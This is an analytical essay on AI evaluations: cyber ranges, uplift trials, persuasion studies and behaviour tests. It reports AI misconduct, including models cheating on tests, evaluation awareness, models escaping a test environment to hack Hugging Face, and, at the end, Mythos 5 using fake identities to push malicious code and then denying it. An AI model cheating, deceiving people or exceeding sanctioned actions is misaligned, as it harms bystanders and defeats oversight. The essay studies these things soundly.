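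The same safeguard came up again in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again asking whether OpenAI had followed its framework. California opened a formal investigation of the attack and announced at the start of October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

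On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press report mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the lawsuit may not affect the February dispute.

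OpenAI's publications were still useful to its critics. The Midas Project needed both the framework and the system card to make its comparison, and an attorney general can't call a promise deceptive unless a company has made it. OpenAI's statements prove that in February 2026 the company said its model lacked long-range autonomy, and the state could use them against it if internal records show that staff believed otherwise. But they don't prove that the model lacked the ability, that the substitute tests were good, or that OpenAI reported every test it ran. Someone independent of OpenAI would have to examine its records or test the model to find out.

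## Capability tests by national institutes

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every run that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a general goal. AISI tested something close to the second condition on a network of its own.

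### Choosing a threat and building the task

An institute first decides which risks it is worried about. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. AISI therefore can't confine its cyber tests to models built for security work.

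Testers then turn the worry into a task with a result they can check. Short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model has to combine many such skills to carry out a complete attack.

A model can do well on the short tasks and still fail on a range, because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each one and can't retry. It will complete the whole attack in about 19 percent of attempts, or about 52 percent if its chance at each step rises to 98 percent. Real models can go back and try again, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how a modest improvement on short tasks can become a large one on a range.

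AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and its designers deliberately built a route through it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

The December range, Zero Energy, is harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has no deliberately planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the details. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the firm. Administrators have their own dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for attacks. The models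 started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a network like this one an attacker can often use it in place of the password.)

A failed run is hard to interpret when testers haven't planted a route, because the network might have no way in. Testers who know the route also know that the range can be solved, and they can give a model credit for getting halfway. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, officials would have learned very little from its failures. The Astra models' successes showed that there was a way in and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it.

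In return, the task is much closer to what a real attacker faces. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, says that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the target. If so, the models found a route that experienced people had missed.

### Getting the model, with its safeguards off

The testers also need access to the model, preferably before customers have it. AISI gets this access through agreements with developers. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

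Four days was a short time for a test in which a typical run took 15 hours. AISI must have run several copies at once, because the 12 runs took more than four days in total. A model that needed a month to get in would have failed on this schedule, whatever its ability.

Private testers face similar deadlines. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, describes testing the same model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The group got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI supplied several variants of one underlying model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards.

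AISI tested all three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as is normal when measuring capability. If a model refuses at the first step, the testers cannot tell whether it could have done the others. That matters because an attacker might find a way round the refusal, steal the model, or wait for a similar one with weaker safeguards. But the results describe each model with its safeguards disabled, and the public version will be much less helpful for an attack.

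According to *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, from the Turkish news site Mynet, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version has tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests. OpenAI also requires extra vetting before it gives anyone broader access.

The reply is fair as far as customers are concerned, but it does little to weaken the finding about capability. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, and a developer is unlikely to change a model's underlying skill much in the few days before launch. AISI could settle any doubt by repeating the range test on the released model, again with safeguards off.

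Institutes also test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits US and UK government testers with helping the company find and fix weaknesses.

### Getting the model's best performance

To get a model's best work, testers choose its instructions, its tools and its *scaffolding*, the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and keep working for hours. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

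The token limit on a test can determine whether a model passes. In early 2026, AISI estimated how fast models were improving on its short cyber tasks and stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, about 29 times as many. Under the 2.5 million limit, AISI would have stopped a typical run early and recorded a failure.

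AISI found that raising the budget caps changed measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve, and the apparent speed of progress. Newer models may be better at using a large budget. If so, testers who keep the old cap for the sake of comparison will underestimate how much newer models have improved.

AISI has raised its estimate of that speed. It tracks the *time horizon* of models, which is how long human experts need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Over a year, the first rate would make the horizon 2.8 times as long and the second nearly 6 times. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

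On Zero Energy, AISI gave the models the objective but no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would require an experiment with human participants.

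### How much ten runs can show

The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports how often models completed AISI's earlier ranges. The original Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 in May. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

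Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. These are the limits because a model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times in about 2.5 percent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three times or fewer about equally rarely.

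| Range and model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Any model that fails ten times | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

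The scores on The Last Ones can't establish that the newer version of Mythos is better, even though successes doubled from 3 to 6 in a month. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, luck alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it is.

By contrast, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only five attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 6,000 tests.

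The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. A developer or an institute might report that a model failed in all ten attempts, but a model that succeeds 31 percent of the time would produce that result in about one of every 40 such tests. An attacker who makes 20 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

More runs would narrow these intervals. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would be about 21 to 40 percent. Money is not the main obstacle. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000 at public prices. That is probably much less than AISI spent over the five months it took to build and secure the range.

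But a hundred runs would all be attempts on the same network. The intervals estimate how often a model would get into Zero Energy. AISI can't calculate a similar interval for company networks in general, because it tested only one of this kind. If that network had an unusual weak spot, the models could find it in 12 runs out of 12 and still fail on almost every other network. The NCSC would learn more about British companies from one run on each of ten different networks than from another hundred runs on this one.

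### Scoring a run

According to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a run on Zero Energy counted as a success if the model produced the correct password hash. This scoring is very clear because nobody had to judge whether an attack plan looked convincing, and a model is very unlikely to guess a hash.

A model might pass a test by cheating, for example by finding the solution in a file the testers left behind or by tampering with the scoring program. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An institute that checked only final answers would have counted some of the runs in which models cheated as evidence of hacking skill.

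To catch cheating, someone has to examine what the model did. A median run used 73.1 million tokens. Many of these were probably the model rereading its own earlier work, but even if only 1 percent were new, evaluators would have roughly half a million words of new text to read per run. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

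The success rate also can't show which of the two Astra models is better, because both succeeded on every completed run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

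### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A success shows that the model has the capability, at least under the test conditions, and later failures don't change that. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed on the next 50 runs, its success rate would fall sharply, but it would still have broken into the network 12 times.

A model's failure at a test task shows only that these testers, with these tools and this budget, didn't get it to succeed. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's own caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

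A failure is more informative, however, when extra effort by the testers does not improve the results. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of tasks is 10 percent with a budget of 1 million tokens, 20 percent with 10 million and 30 percent with 100 million. It is still improving at the largest budget, so an official can learn little from its failures on the remaining tasks. If the rate were 10 percent at all three budgets, and stayed there when a second team tried different tools, the failures would be much more likely to reflect a limit in the model. An institute that wants people to rely on its finding that a model failed should therefore publish how the results changed with effort.

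Whether a model succeeds also depends on the test conditions. AISI's technical report describes many of these, some of which made the task easier for the models and others harder.

| Condition on Zero Energy | Effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Helped, compared with the public version |
| No security team watching or responding | Helped |
| Router error gave access to internal systems from the start | Helped |
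| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Helped |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Helped, compared with a fully updated network |
| No internet access and no human guidance | Probably hurt |
| Limited budget and scaffolding | Probably hurt |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear |

The router error is the most awkward of these. The designers meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let a model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network and reach protected systems directly. The model still had no passwords, so it had plenty left to do. But AISI had meant to test a whole attack, and instead it tested what a model can do once it is inside. AISI's review had not caught the mistake. The next version will correct it and test starting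 positions both outside and inside the network.

AISI says the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since more effort could only reveal more of it. But a 100 percent success rate in the test is not a minimum for attacks on real companies, because several conditions favoured the models, and a real attacker would also have to get in from outside and avoid being noticed.

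*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides some evidence about what active defenders would change. It tested an AI attacker on a simulated network with and without an AI defender. With the defender, the attacker needed 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and took over 6 machines instead of 11. The attacker still gained control of the network, because the defender changed the passwords but left the new ones readable in the monitoring records.

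The attacker there was a different model, and a human security team might do better or worse than the AI defender. Eight extra hours could be enough for people to notice and disconnect the affected machines, if anyone is on duty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found little recent progress in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52 percent of evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent.

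The NCSC read the result similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That judgement draws on the NCSC's experience of how companies protect themselves, which AISI's test could not supply. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

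I find no reason to treat the surprise as part of the score, but it does say something about the institute's forecasts.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The range took five months to build, and if the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in that time. AISI has warned that models may overtake new ranges before it finishes developing them.

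### American assessments of Chinese models

The American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed, has published assessments of Chinese models. It doesn't need the developers' permission, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them unpublished. The American models did better on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

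In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

A finding that a model trails the leaders is relative and doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Models that trail in July may match what the leaders could do in the winter, and by April the leaders could take over a small, weakly defended network. A low score is also less reassuring for an open model, because after its release thousands of people can try new tools and larger budgets or train it further.

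CAISI's role as the American industry's main contact in government raises a question of independence too, because a finding that American models are ahead suits that industry. Researchers elsewhere can use the open weights to check CAISI's scores on the public benchmarks, but not on the unpublished ones. AISI's part in the Kimi assessment makes that result somewhat more credible.

### Testing on unpublished data

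In July 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced a wider scheme called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will use exclusive, unpublished data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Keeping test data private is meant to stop models from being tested on material they have already seen. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 50 of them were in a model's training data. The model answers all 50 correctly, along with 60 percent of the other 150. It scores 70 percent, but would score only 60 percent on new questions. If a rival trained on none of the questions scores 65 percent, the published ranking puts the weaker model first.

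Outsiders can't look for mistakes in private questions, so they have to trust NIST to have checked them. The questions also may not stay private. If testers send them to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy and train its next model on them. NIST would need either the developer's agreement not to do this or a supply of new questions.

### Do evaluators agree?

Two evaluators who test the same model can seem to contradict each other. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then reported that the same model broke into a hardened network on all 11 completed runs.

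Both may be right. Zero Energy had an unintended opening in its router, a disabled Windows protection and no security team, so Irregular might not have called it fully hardened. AISI may also have given the model more time. The difference matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "hardened". AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's rating, but whether a model meets the definition depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened, and evaluators have no common standard for that.

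Institutes have tried to reduce such differences by testing together. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2025 AISI described an international joint exercise on testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

These exercises are meant mainly to improve methods. When several teams run the same task, they find out which instructions are ambiguous and which settings change the score. The exercises are weaker evidence that a finding is correct, because teams that share a task also share its flaws. If Zero Energy's router error had been in a joint exercise, every institute would have reported the same inflated result. The check would be much stronger if two institutes built their own networks separately and reached the same conclusion.

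A single evaluator can get very different results from the same runs. In June 2026 METR published a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. The figure was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a human expert 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 percent, and the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they leave out the cheated runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70 percent, and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

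None of these rules is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. Leaving out the cheated runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which overestimates the model if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it didn't do, though in a hacking test the cheating may itself take some skill.

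METR did not consider the figures robust. An official could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol can do some tasks that take people more than a working day, but the gap between 11 and 270 hours is too wide for planning. An official who saw only one of these figures might expect the model to handle jobs of a day and a half or projects lasting more than six working weeks, depending on which figure it was.

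## Randomised trials with people

Work in biology still requires someone to handle the cells and reagents, unlike some cyberattacks, which a model could carry out on its own. Officials therefore need to know how much a model helps that person, and test scores are a poor guide to that help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a novice using such a model may not know what to ask, may miss a wrong answer, or may ruin the experiment even with perfect advice.

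Researchers use randomised trials to measure *uplift*, the difference a model makes to what people achieve. Suppose they recruit 200 novices and randomly choose 100 to get a chatbot as well as the internet. If people chose for themselves, the more able ones might pick the chatbot and make it look more useful than it is. In the trial, 30 people with the chatbot complete the task, compared with 20 without it. The success rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher in the chatbot group, or 1.5 times as high. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the chatbot might have had no effect or might have doubled the success rate.

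Careful researchers also *preregister* a trial, which means recording which outcome is the main one before they collect any data. If the chatbot has no effect, a team that measures 20 outcomes can still expect about one to look statistically significant by chance. Without preregistration, the team could present that outcome as its main finding.

### Persuading people about politics

AISI's largest trials of this kind are about political persuasion, and the journal *Science* published the first set in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

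A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 11.8 points further than the control group's, compared with 8.6 points for a version from seven months earlier that is thought to be the same size. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by choosing, at each turn, the reply that another model predicted would be most persuasive. The small model used less than a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a law based on computing power could fail to cover a very persuasive system.

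Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better but made its claims less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that people may not choose to have such long political conversations outside a survey.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford released in June 2026 and since revised. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a model. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In most groups of human persuaders,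 the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 championship debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

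AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write quickly. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A real campaign would have no reason to limit its model this way. But its staff could paste in prepared text, which the experiment didn't allow, so AI's lead might be smaller in practice.

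In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. The preprint's claim that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers is based on these figures. The 14.7-pence gap is fairly certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed the same, AI would be about 11 times as effective at the bottom of that range and 2.3 times at the top.

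Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the political experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading would matter little to a campaign that talked to voters in the last week before an election, or to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

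### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published laboratory trial of AI help for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results, and a METR researcher was one of its senior authors. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers. The funders had no authority over the design, but each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication.

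The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they worked four hours a day, five days a week. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use it along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff gave neither group instructions for the experiments, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

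The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the core tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble two circular pieces of DNA called plasmids, and then produce a harmless virus carrying a gene that makes cells glow green. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though this difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how healthy cells look and how to handle them.

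### What "no significant difference" means

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 percent is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

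Too few participants finished for the trial to support a stronger conclusion. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 percent.

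Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI would succeed about 1.4 times as often as people with the internet alone, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices can do a task with the internet alone, this means an estimated 28 percent could do it with AI, with an interval of 15 to 52 percent. Under the model, there is an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps at all.

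The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered result, but it does make a fivefold effect from those models look unlikely. An official deciding whether to require safeguards should consider the top of the interval as well as the middle, because a 2.6-fold increase could matter a great deal if many people tried.

### Why the result dates quickly

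By November 2026 the trial's models were well over a year old. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, found direct evidence that the models' age matters when they reviewed participants' chats and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

To build the plasmids, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, and 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. The 21 percent figure had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. The people who chose correctly may also have been better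 in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with the right fragments.

Some of the failures therefore came from bad advice, which a better model can correct. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is still useful as a record of how often novices succeed without AI, and as a warning against judging models by their scores alone. It provides little evidence of what the same novices could do with a model from late 2026. Developers have also begun to test whether a model can do more of the work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

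### Trials that governments ran or commissioned

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds are not the same as probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54 percent, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

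This result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because writing a protocol is desk work. Another study, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. A government that relied only on desk studies could easily overestimate what people can do in a laboratory.

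AISI commissioned RAND to run a 157-person trial of AI's use in cyberattacks between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found mostly insignificant effects on completing a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so these provide little evidence about how much AI helps. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

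RAND published the study in May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack without human help. Once a model can do that, what a novice can do depends less on their own skill and more on whether they can access the model and bypass its safeguards.

### Cost, ethics and the choice of participants

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model predict what people can do with it. Between trials, developers could tighten the safeguards on models that run on their own servers, but not on models whose weights anyone can already download.

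Smaller trials are quicker but show much less. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on laboratory trials as pilots with ten participants or fewer. In a trial with four people in each group, the difference would not be statistically significant even if all four people with AI succeeded and only one without it did. Governments have started with small trials too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried to make bacteria produce a small protein.

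No ethics board would let volunteers try to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to obtain materials without attracting attention. In other ways they had a harder time than a real attacker might, because they couldn't study the subject at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Some attackers wouldn't be novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. Trials with experts would be more relevant to such groups, but experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

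The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can test this judgement directly, but ministers shouldn't assume that a fivefold uplift in a trial means a fivefold rise in danger.

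## Tests of how AI agents behave

In a trial with novices, a person decides what to do with the model's advice. An AI agent working alone makes many of those decisions itself, so officials also need to know what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

### Ability and tendency

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. A model's tendency to do something is how often it does it, which depends on the situation.

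Suppose testers give an agent 100 jobs that it could finish more easily by breaking a rule. Fifty of the jobs are easy, and it breaks the rule in one of them. The other fifty are nearly impossible, and it breaks the rule in 20. The overall rate is 21 percent, but it would have been 2 percent with only the easy jobs and 40 percent with only the hard ones. Testers can't tell from these figures how often the agent will break the rule for customers, because nobody knows how often customers will give it nearly impossible jobs.

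A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and act differently as a result. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model can fake good behaviour much more easily than it can fake success at a task. It could still hide a skill by deliberately doing badly.

AISI gets some evidence about models' tendencies from its cyber tests. It defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach its goal. In results published on 21 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A week later, AISI found a far more serious case in its own systems.

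### The July incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a machine used for a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

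| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent had targeted two developers who had nothing to do with the test because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it.

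AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The Record reports that AISI said earlier cases of AI deception that METR had documented were aimed at automated graders, not people.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Even if they had been, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 10 to 36 percent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The incident shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way without being told to, but the 21 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often it does. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

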